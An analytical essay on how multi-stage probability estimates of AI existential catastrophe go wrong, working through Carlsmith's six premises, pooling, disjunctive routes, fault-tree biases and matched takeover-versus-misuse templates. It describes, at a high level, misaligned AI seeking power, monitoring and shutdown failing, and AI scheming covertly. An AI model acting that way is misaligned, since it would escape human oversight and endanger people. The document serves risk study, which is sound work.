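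Suppose two analysts both start at 10%, find separate evidence that triples the odds, and report 25% (the author's own example). Multiplying their reported odds of 1 to 3 counts the prior twice and gives 1 to 9, or 10%, as if neither had found anything. Removing the extra prior gives even odds, or 50%. If they had found the same piece of evidence, the answer would be 25%. A reader who sees only the two reports of 25% can't tell whether the evidence was shared.

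The method has one advantage over a chain. If a cautious person understates every likelihood ratio by raising it to the same power below 1, the final odds will be too close to the prior odds, but they won't depend on how finely the person divides the evidence. Power rules pass the granularity-invariance check for the same reason.

However, the analyst needs a prior, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base one on. Given the same evidence, someone who starts at 0.5% ends with odds about ten times lower than someone who starts at 5%. The analyst must also judge how likely a failed test would be if catastrophe were coming by *any* path, and she can't account for paths she has never imagined.

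### Undoing the pull toward the middle

The pull toward the middle shrinks log-odds toward zero, so an analyst can try to reverse it by multiplying them by a factor above 1. This is the same as raising the odds to a power:

corrected odds = (stated odds)ᵏ, with k above 1

In the earlier illustration, the true risk is 30% and the analyst splits the path into six equal stages. Each stage should be 82% but comes out as 72%. Multiplying the odds at each stage by 1.57 turns the 72% back into 82%, which restores the 30% total. The table applies the same factor to the illustration's other rows. The arithmetic here and in the next few paragraphs is the author's own.

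| Stages | Total from stated figures | Total after correcting each stage | Factor that would restore 30% exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 29% | 1.47 |
| 3 | 24% | 32% | 1.46 |
| 6 | 14% | 30% | 1.57 |
| 12 | 5% | 22% | 1.75 |

Applying a single correction factor narrows the range of answers from 5–36% to 22–32%. The answers still differ because the illustration shrinks probabilities by a fixed proportion, and stretching log-odds doesn't exactly reverse that.

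The correction has to come before the stage probabilities are multiplied. Applying the same factor to the six-stage total of 14% lowers it to 6%, which makes the error worse.

The correction's effect depends on the figures. Daniel Kokotajlo's six stages, all 75% or higher, multiply to 44%, but he put his real view at 65%. A factor of 1.5 on each stage gives 66%. The pull could therefore explain his gap, but so could missing routes. Carlsmith's total again barely moves, because two of his six figures are below 50%. A factor of 1.57 raises it from 5.1% to 5.6%, and no factor raises it above 5.7%.

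### Where the factor could come from

A factor's reliability depends on the data behind it. In *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, Zhang and Maloney (2012) found very similar distortions of probability and frequency across many cognitive, perceptual and motor tasks. They model a person's perceived log-odds as a straight-line function of the true log-odds. This supports the general form of the correction, but a straight line has two parameters. One is the slope, which the factor reverses. The other sets the crossover, the probability that people perceive correctly and toward which they pull other probabilities.

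The formula above assumes a crossover at 50%, which is the natural guess for a yes-or-no stage if people start from equal shares, as Fox and Clemen suggest. But a small change in the crossover changes the result a great deal, so an analyst who is free to choose it can get almost any answer they like. If Carlsmith's figures had drifted toward 30% instead, a factor of 1.57 would raise his 40% premises to 46%, and his total would become 13% rather than 5.6% (the author's own arithmetic).

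The distortion also varies between people. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a series of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite, and a factor above 1 would make those few people's figures worse. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, from Zhang's laboratory, proposes that the internal log-odds scale has a limited range. If so, a person may state the same figure for a 99% stage and a 99.9% stage, and no factor can separate the two.

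In tasks like these the experimenter knows the right answer, but researchers can fit a factor for forecasts of real events only once the outcomes are known.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) did this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, with a forecasting tournament that had nearly 2,000 participants in its first year. They pooled the forecasts on each of 80 questions with two possible answers and searched for the factor that would have given the best Brier score.

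| Forecasts pooled | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These are big improvements, although Baron and colleagues chose each factor after seeing the outcomes. Their explanation matters more for stage-based estimates than the size of the gain. Averages move toward the middle partly because large errors on very likely events are mostly underestimates. The median avoids that problem, but it needed a factor too. They suggest that each forecaster sensibly gives a less extreme probability to allow for information that others may have. If five people all started from 50% and each now says 60% based on separate evidence, together they justify about 88% (the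 author's arithmetic).

Under that explanation, each forecaster's 60% can be perfectly calibrated even though the average is too close to 50%. A factor fitted to crowds therefore doesn't justify making one analyst's six figures more extreme. Baron and colleagues also mention cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

For a crowd, the right factor depends on how much its members know in common, which is the subject of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument had all read the same report, and many of them then debated it on a shared platform. So their pooled figures probably need less stretching than those of 2,000 people who had each read different news.

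Tests on language models since 2025 have had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* multiplied the log odds of its forecasts by √3, a factor taken from earlier theoretical work, which improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the factor to the same questions gave 0.1071, but fitting it to a different set gave 0.1104, only about half the improvement. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied √3 to another group of forecasts and worsened their score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made the forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent, increasing the squared error by 61%, probably because stretching the odds enlarges existing mismatches. For example, forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite add up to 110% before stretching and 117% after (the author's own illustration).

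If a factor loses half its value, or turns harmful, between one set of short-term questions and another, we have little reason to trust it on a catastrophe before 2070. *AIA Forecaster* also warns that a factor moves a forecast in the wrong direction if the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. For example, Carlsmith gave 40% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. If the right figure is 60%, a factor of 1.57 moves his estimate to 35%.

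An analyst can still use the method to test how sensitive a total is. Factors between 1 and 1.75 keep Carlsmith's estimate between 5% and 6% but raise Kokotajlo's from 44% to over 70%. The pull toward the middle, if it exists, is therefore a much greater concern for Kokotajlo's estimate than for Carlsmith's.

### Pooling several people's estimates

Odds also offer a way to combine estimates from different people. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds, gives more weight to extreme answers than an ordinary average does. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

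The ordinary average and the geometric mean of the odds can give very different estimates of AI risk. The lowest and highest totals from Carlsmith's reviewers were 0.00002% and 77%. Their ordinary average is about 39%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.08% (the author's own arithmetic).

*Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the ordinary average when one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the person asking doesn't know which to trust. Tammet and colleagues' derivations support this, since averaging is exact when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Geometric pooling is exact when, for instance, both reports repeat the same evidence. The reviewers disagreed about how hard alignment is and how AI systems will behave, and at most one of two incompatible views can be right, so the ordinary average is easier to defend for their estimates.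 They had read the same report, which might seem to favour geometric pooling, but a single reviewer at 0.00002% should not be able to cancel out another at 77%.

Geometric pooling does better when extreme answers are informative and middling ones aren't. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers a system that runs the same question five times and records 50% whenever a run fails. If four runs say 95% and one fails, the ordinary average drops by nine points, while the average of log-odds drops by only about four. However, the ordinary average's Brier score is guaranteed to be no worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, and the proof doesn't apply to averaging log-odds.

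In *AIA Forecaster* the choice hardly mattered. With a factor of √3, the ordinary average scored 0.1076 and the geometric mean 0.1085.

Pooling stage by stage distorts the total here too, as it did with the superforecasters' medians, but here the total can also come out too high. In the author's own example, one person gives two stages 90% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 90%. Geometric pooling of the odds makes each stage 60%, so the product is 36%, twice the 18% that each person believes.

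Pooling can improve a forecast in a way that rescaling can't, because another forecaster may know something the first doesn't. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared the two methods using language models as forecasters. It rescaled each weaker forecaster separately by fitting a slope and a shift in log-odds. In most of its 16 comparison groups, the best rescaled forecaster still did worse than the best pooled pair.

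### Weak conditioning and missing routes in odds

An analyst can't find out how much a later stage depends on an earlier one by switching from probabilities to odds. In the two-worlds example, the person who revised each stage only halfway got 12% instead of the correct 26.6%. Restating that person's stage estimates as odds still gives 12%.

Stretching them by 1.57 gives 24%. The total improves only because two unrelated errors happen to push a chain of likely stages in the same direction. The factor also changes the first figure, which was correct, from 60% to 65%. Where early stages make later ones *less* likely, the same factor makes the total worse. If two stages each look 70% likely by themselves, but the second has only a 40% chance once the first has happened, the right total is 28%. Multiplying the two 70% figures gives 49%, and stretching them first raises the result to 63% (the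 author's arithmetic).

Working in odds does not make missing routes to catastrophe easier to see. The odds of 18.5 to 1 are against all six of Carlsmith's premises being true, so they leave out catastrophes that happen by other routes. He thought those routes might add two percentage points, which would shorten the odds against catastrophe to 13 to 1. No formula for combining the six stages could have supplied those two points.

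## Adding other routes to the same outcome

A product of stages covers only the route on which every stage happens, so it is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. To estimate the total probability, an analyst has to add the other routes. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to judge how far the routes overlap and to estimate the probabilities of routes that the first model left out, often because nobody had thought much about them.

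### Sorting futures by the first stage that fails

The law of total probability divides the future into cases that can't occur together and that cover every possibility, then adds up the outcome's probability across them:

P(outcome) = P(case 1) × P(outcome | case 1) + P(case 2) × P(outcome | case 2) + …

Six premises that can each be true or false make 64 combinations, which is too many to judge. Sorting futures by the first premise that fails leaves only seven cases, and Carlsmith's 2021 figures already determine how likely each one is. The author made up the risks in the third column of the table, except for the zeros and the 100%.

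| First premise to fail | Probability of the case | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible | 35% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 13% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 31% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 8% | 0% | 0% |
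| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| None fails | 5.1% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.7% |

The zeros are based on a remark by Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He told Soares that basically any story of a power-seeking catastrophe implies the last three premises, so no route can skip them. He also considered the first premise close to a minimum requirement. The two main candidates left for what might "slip through the cracks" were catastrophes without strong incentives and catastrophes in which alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway".

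For Carlsmith's 5% to miss half the risk, the second and third cases in the table would have to contribute another 5.1 points. Their combined probability is 44%, so their average risk would have to be about 12%. Carlsmith's figures put the risk at 25% when the first three premises are all true, so a world with weak incentives or manageable alignment would have to be about half as dangerous as one with strong incentives and very hard alignment. Carlsmith doubted that the missing scenarios held anything close to half of the total risk, and he would have added a percentage point or two for them.

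A shortcut gets to the same place from the other end. The analyst imagines that the catastrophe has happened and asks how likely it is that every listed premise came true along the way. Then:

P(outcome) = P(all stages) / P(all stages | outcome)

If the six premises cover 80% of the total risk, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes a total of 6.4%. If they cover 50%, the total is 10.2%. Carlsmith's own adjustment for other routes implies a share between 71% and 83%. Lifland's estimates of 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any AI catastrophe imply 75–86%. Lifland's allowance for other routes is much bigger than Carlsmith's in percentage points, but about the same as a share of the total (this report's calculation).

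There is a good argument for putting this share high. Most combinations in which at least one premise fails hardly ever end in catastrophe, although a long list of premises has so many of these combinations that the missing routes sound important. On this view, critics of stage-based estimates worry too much about missing routes and too little about weak conditioning. The alignment premise is an exception. Humanity might lose control to large networks of AI systems that are each aligned, because the network as a whole behaves like an agent that nobody designed.

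That argument works for Carlsmith's premises because he wrote most of them as requirements for a power-seeking catastrophe. It doesn't work for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten factors, because AGI might not need several of them. It would also be weaker for Carlsmith's premises if the outcome were any catastrophe involving AI, including deliberate misuse by people.

### Combining routes that overlap

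An analyst may prefer to list whole routes to a catastrophe, estimate each one, and then calculate the chance that at least one occurs. For example, the main route might have a 5% chance and three others 3% each.

It can't be less than 5%, because the main route alone is that likely. It can't be more than 14%, the sum of all four. In general:

largest single route ≤ P(at least one route) ≤ sum of all routes

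The total ranges from 5%, if the other three routes happen only when the main one does, to 14%, if no two routes ever happen together. If the routes' probabilities add up to more than 100%, the upper limit is 100%.

If the routes are independent, there is an exact answer, the OR formula. The outcome fails to happen only if every route fails, so the analyst multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one:

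P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the routes are independent, the combined probability here is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97³, or 13.3%. This is close to the upper limit because independent routes with small probabilities rarely coincide. Analysts can easily miss that assuming independence puts their estimate near the top of the range, because the assumption sounds neutral.

Routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent, since most become more likely if alignment is hard. In the next table, none of the four routes can lead to catastrophe unless a shared condition is met. If it is met, the routes are independent. Each route's overall probability, either 5% or 3%, is the same in every row. The author chose the figures for illustration.

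| Chance that the shared condition is met | Main route, if it is met | Each other route, if it is met | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 20% | 12% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 100% | 60% | 5.0% |

With the same four route figures, the total ranges from 5% to 13.3% depending on how much the routes overlap, so the analyst has to estimate the overlap as well as the routes. Moderate dependence has little effect on the total, which stays fairly stable until the shared condition becomes quite unlikely.

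A common cause makes a chain of stages more likely than the product of their unconditional probabilities, as in the two-worlds example. But it lowers the chance that at least one of several routes succeeds, because the successes are concentrated in the same few worlds. Estimates that ignore dependence will therefore tend to be too low for a chain and too high for a set of alternative routes.

Some of the confusion about overlap comes from wording. "A 3% chance of catastrophe through an arms race" might mean that an arms race is what causes the catastrophe. Humanity can permanently lose control only once, so these figures don't overlap, and the analyst should add them. But the phrase could also mean that an arms race would have been enough by itself to cause a catastrophe, whether or not something else caused one first. Adding figures of this kind counts some catastrophes twice. The analyst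 can avoid this by putting the routes in a fixed order and asking for each route's probability, assuming that no earlier route has led to catastrophe. With those conditional figures, the OR formula is exact whether or not the routes are independent.

No list of routes is complete, so many models include a leak term, a probability reserved for unlisted routes. It enters the OR formula as one more route. A leak of 2% raises the 13.3% above to 15.0%. It is hard to find a basis for the 2%, and the research organisation SaferAI sets its leak terms to zero in the Monte Carlo models discussed later. Readers can easily see and criticise a zero, but the total is still a lower bound.

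### Chains for catastrophe and chains for safety

Soares thinks Carlsmith's problem is more fundamental than a few missing routes. He told Carlsmith that people should use alternatives more heavily in their models. Because both of Carlsmith's framings give humanity several chances to escape, Soares also recommended building a second chain in which survival needs several things to go right, and reconciling it with the chain for catastrophe.

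Soares's example has three requirements for humanity to be alive in 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. He used them to show how it feels to reason through a chain of requirements for survival.

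Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that it depends on whether humanity needs all three. Humanity surely has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. The 22.5% leaves out these other routes to survival, so it is only a lower bound. His critics make the same point about estimates of catastrophe.

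If catastrophe has at least a 5% chance and survival at least a 22.5% chance, the two chains together only place the risk between 5% and 77.5%. Where it falls in that range depends on what happens in the futures in which neither chain is complete. If humanity survives in half of the cases where at least one of Soares's three requirements fails, the risk is 39%. If it survives in nine tenths of them, the risk is 8%. These two figures are this report's own arithmetic and treat survival as the absence of Carlsmith's catastrophe.

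Soares's advice is a useful check because it makes the analyst say what happens when things go partly wrong, but it doesn't in itself favour his conclusion. Soares and Carlsmith agreed that some arguments need many things to be true and others offer many alternatives. They disagreed about which kind the AI risk argument is, and a formula can't settle that disagreement.

Lifland would rather ask how humanity reaches a lasting safe state, and compares the problem to a strategy board game in which players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, the final position is one where aligned systems are widespread and nobody is likely to create a dangerous one. A stable position along the way might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, safe systems that help police dangerous ones, and a lot of alignment research.

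He puts the question this way mainly because of the number of developers. Safety requires that no developer *ever* deploys a system that takes over, whereas Carlsmith's premises encourage a reader to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. Suppose ten developers each have a 3% chance of deploying a system that does. If the chances are independent, the OR formula gives a 26% chance that at least one of them will. If all ten use the same training method, and it fails for all of them or for none, the chance is still 3% (the author's own figures). Counting developers can raise the estimate a lot, but only to the extent that they can fail independently.

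Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures is too broad, because an analyst would then have to consider misuse of aligned AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. He accepted that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system, and that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That narrower question seems the right one to ask alongside Carlsmith's, since both concern the same outcome.

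### What people forget when a list leaves it out

Analysts often end a list with an "other" category and trust themselves to give it a sensible figure. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people can do this, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and results.

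One group of college students saw six named branches plus "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions told all three groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who noticed what was missing should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

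| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29) | Second shortened tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "Other" if it had absorbed the removed branches | | 47% | 61% |

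People gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did only somewhat better, giving "other" 22% when it should have had 44%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This result is more worrying for an analyst who wants a total.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which causes belong in "other" (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Telling people that the list is incomplete might help with misplaced trust, but it won't help them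 think of the missing causes.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by the missing branches, although they still adjusted too little. But nobody has experience of AI catastrophes comparable to that of a mechanic who has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start.

In these experiments, "other" received between 30% and 49% of what it should have, so a 2% leak term that was too small by the same factor should have been 4–7% (the author's own arithmetic). I would not rely much on that calculation, because the experimenters removed some of the biggest branches, while an analyst has usually listed the biggest routes and forgotten smaller ones. The "correct" figures also come from other people's answers to the full tree, not from garage records, and a full list has its own bias.

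### How a list of routes can inflate the total

In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States has a natural cause. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Splitting a description into its parts can therefore make the same event seem more likely, while splitting up the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

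*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the same effect among doctors. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

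In a second test, 52 expert physicians considered the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% even though only one of the outcomes can happen. When medical students considered just two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or not, the averages added up to 99%. So people underrate alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrating whatever they are asked about.

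If an analyst asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe by each of four separate routes, each estimate may be too high because each question mentions one route and leaves the rest of the future unspecified. The sum can then be much too high even if each estimate looks modest. This is called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

The pull toward the middle can also cause it. The next table divides a true risk of 10% among equally likely independent routes and applies the formula used earlier for a chain of stages. The figures are the author's own illustration.

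| Routes | True figure per route | Stated figure per route | Total from the OR formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 17% | 44% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 16% | 65% |
| 12 | 0.9% | 16% | 87% |

The formula is too crude for such small probabilities, since hardly anyone would estimate a 0.9% risk at 16%. But overstating each of the twelve routes by even one percentage point raises the total to 20%, twice the true risk.

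The OR formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each route to disaster, so a list of routes is also a chain of stages that must all go well for humanity to stay safe. Max Harms's imaginary forecaster built such a chain by giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year of the century. An analyst who distrusts a long chain should distrust a long list of alternatives to the same degree.

People rarely list the routes to an outcome and add up their probabilities. More often they call the case for the outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a large total. The number of routes proves very little by itself, since twenty routes at 0.01% each add up to only 0.2%.

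Still, a higher total is sometimes more accurate. Death rates given by Slovic and colleagues imply that disease caused about 92% of American deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide (the author's calculation), so the people who judged the parts and reached 73% were closer to the truth than those who said 58%. Among the heart-attack physicians, higher totals were less accurate, because all four groups overestimated the frequencies in the medical literature. Listing routes reminds people of real possibilities but also leads them to give those possibilities too much weight. The experiments don't show which effect will be larger for AI risk.

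An analyst can at least ask for the total twice, once directly and once route by route. If the route figures add up to more than the direct figure, either the direct figure left something out or some of the route figures are too high. Going through the routes one at a time may show which.

### Treating a flaw in the argument as a route

So far every route has been a way for the world to go wrong, but the analyst's reasoning can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

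P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

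The chance of a flaw may well be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues' test case was the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

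The formula matters most for the lowest estimates of AI risk. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report gave a total of 0.00002%, or one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total becomes 0.01%, which is 500 times higher (the author's own figures). Multiplying many small probabilities can easily produce a total lower than anyone's judgment is reliable enough to support.

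For a moderate estimate like Carlsmith's 5%, the correction could raise or lower the total. Suppose there is a 30% chance that his six-premise argument is seriously misguided. If the risk in that case is 15%, the total rises to 8%. If the risk is instead 2%, because the worry about power-seeking rests on a confusion, the total falls to about 4%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the correction to raise an estimate only when the original figure is so low that almost any alternative would be higher.

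"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument's soundness into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For a six-stage product, the calculation is the smallest concern, but mistakes are still possible, as when two superforecasters gave totals that matched their probability for a single premise. If someone gives each part a 90% chance of being sound, the argument has a 27% chance of being flawed. That figure is itself a stage-based estimate, so it has the usual problems of such estimates.

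Adding a second argument reduces the risk of relying entirely on flawed reasoning if the two arguments could fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Three-stage and six-stage versions of an argument by the same analyst aren't independent, because they share nearly all their assumptions.

An argument can be unsound because it omits a route. An analyst who has already added a leak term for unlisted routes should therefore exclude them from P(X|not A) to avoid counting the same catastrophes twice.

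## Using the same level of detail for compared pathways

An analyst comparing two risks can rank them wrongly by splitting one pathway into more stages than the other. Carlsmith divided takeover by misaligned AI into six premises, while forecasters often judge catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, in one or two steps. If takeover then looks less likely than misuse, the reason may be that it was divided into more stages.

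The pull toward the middle is enough to produce such a gap. Under the formula used earlier, a true risk of 30% is estimated at 28% when split into two equal stages and 14% when split into six, so one of two equal risks looks twice as large as the other. The estimates can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A takeover risk of 40% is estimated at 18% in six stages, while a misuse risk of 25% is estimated at 25% in two (the author's own illustration). The longer chain also has more later stages whose probabilities the analyst may revise too little, and more stages that some route to disaster could skip.

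### What matching requires

Matching means giving each pathway in a comparison the same number of stages and ensuring that corresponding stages mark comparable milestones and leave comparable uncertainty. Pathways with equal numbers of stages are still unmatched if their corresponding stages differ in either respect.

Suppose a misuse pathway with a true risk of 3% has five stages at 95% and one at 3.9%, while a takeover pathway with a true risk of 5% has six stages at 61%. The same pull toward 50% changes the misuse estimate to 6.4% and the takeover estimate to 3.6% (author's figures). Misuse then looks nearly twice as likely as takeover, although its true risk is lower and both pathways have six stages. The misuse estimate rises because almost all of that pathway's uncertainty is in one stage, and the pull greatly increases that stage's probability.

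The analyst should also use the same outcome, deadline and assumptions about safeguards for both pathways. She has to ask the matched questions afresh, because multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities together in pairs gives three stages but leaves the total at 5.1%, including any bias from the original split.

### A shared template

Five stages can describe both pathways, at least roughly. The misuse column draws on Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose threat-modelling questions cover what the AI system can do, who might misuse it and what they would do with it.

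| Stage | Takeover by misaligned AI | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | An AI system could gain and keep power over people | An AI system could give attackers crucial help that they lack |
| A harmful aim is present | Training has left the system with goals that conflict with human control | Somebody who can get access wants to kill a very large number of people |
| An attempt is made | The system acts to gain power | The attacker uses the system in a serious attempt |
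| Defences fail | Monitoring, shutdown and government action do not stop the system | Refusals, access controls, screening of suppliers and police work do not stop the attacker |
| Harm reaches catastrophic scale | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses control, or dies | The attack kills a comparable share of humanity |

The second stage is the worst match between the misuse and takeover pathways, because the milestones correspond but differ in how uncertain they are. Some people already want to kill large numbers of others, so for misuse the stage is close to certain if it refers to anyone in the world, but much less certain if it refers only to people with the necessary access and persistence. For takeover, the stage is one of the main points in dispute, as the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's figures for the alignment premise showed.

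The probability of the third stage depends on how many attempts people make, but the stage does not show that number. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one success. An analyst who pictures a single attacker will miss this. Takeover may also involve repeated attempts, by different systems or copies of one system, but copies are likely to share weaknesses, so the outcomes of their attempts are less independent.

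The last two stages are hard to separate for takeover. The blog Astral Codex Ten breaks extinction from AI into three steps: human-level AI arrives, it is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. Its author doubts this breakdown because early systems may be misaligned but too weak to matter. If the second step instead refers to the first AI *capable* of killing everyone, the third step is certain by definition. The last two stages are easier to separate for misuse, since an attacker can get past every safeguard and still cause an outbreak that kills few people.

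Carlsmith's premises don't fit exactly into the five stages either. The incentives premise belongs partly with capability, because it concerns whether anyone builds the systems. The trillion dollars of damage he describes requires both an attempt and some failure of defences. His last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a moral judgment and has no counterpart for an attack that simply kills people. Copying his figures into the table therefore wouldn't produce a matched comparison.

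### Matched estimates can still be wrong

Matching the level of detail removes a false gap between equal risks, provided that the uncertainty is spread in the same way. It doesn't correct the level of either estimate or preserve the ratio between unequal risks. The table applies the usual formula to two pathways with true risks of 30% and 3%, each divided into the same number of equally likely stages. The figures are the author's own illustration.

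| Stages in each pathway | True risk of 30% appears as | True risk of 3% appears as | Ratio (truly 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 17% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 28% | 7.4% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 24% | 5.0% | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14% | 2.5% | 5.7 |
| 12 | 5.3% | 0.9% | 6.2 |

The two risks are in the right order in every row, but the ratio between them is always too small. Adding stages brings the ratio closer to 10, but under this formula it never exceeds 6.7, and by the time it gets near that limit both estimates are far too low. Anyone deciding how to divide a budget between two risks needs to know the ratio as well as the order.

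An unmatched comparison can, by luck, come closer to the true ratio of 10 than a matched one. If the analyst splits the 30% risk into two stages and the 3% risk into six, her estimates are 28% and 2.5%, a ratio of about 11. If she reverses the splits, they are 14% and 7.4%, a ratio of 1.9. She doesn't know the true risks, so she can't tell which mismatch will give the more accurate ratio.

### How risk modellers choose their stages

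Published risk models rarely divide takeover and misuse side by side, but two short formulas come close to a matched pair. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. They give this as a simplified way to break up a scenario:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

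*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) has a formula of the same shape for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned goals:

P(scheming AI causes unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

Each formula goes from ability to action to harm and has explicit conditions, but they differ in ways that affect a comparison. The scheming formula covers the lifecycle of one AI system, while Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors choose the time frame. The evidence for the action factor also differs. Analysts can study how people have misused other technologies, but *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes the science of alignment as too young for a safety argument to depend mainly on it. The paper recommends the formula for organising reasoning but warns that numbers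 from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

Wisakanto and colleagues let the number of steps and their level of detail vary with the danger, rather than expecting three factors to suit every case. They use fewer steps for direct technical harms and more for harms that spread through society. They also tell assessors to consider how one step affects the next and how often each step has an opportunity to happen.

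Their likelihood scale offers some protection against uneven splitting. It has nine broad bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one in a trillion. The 28% and 14% from the opening example are both in the top band, so the false gap disappears. But splitting the same risk into twelve stages gives 5%, which falls into a lower band.

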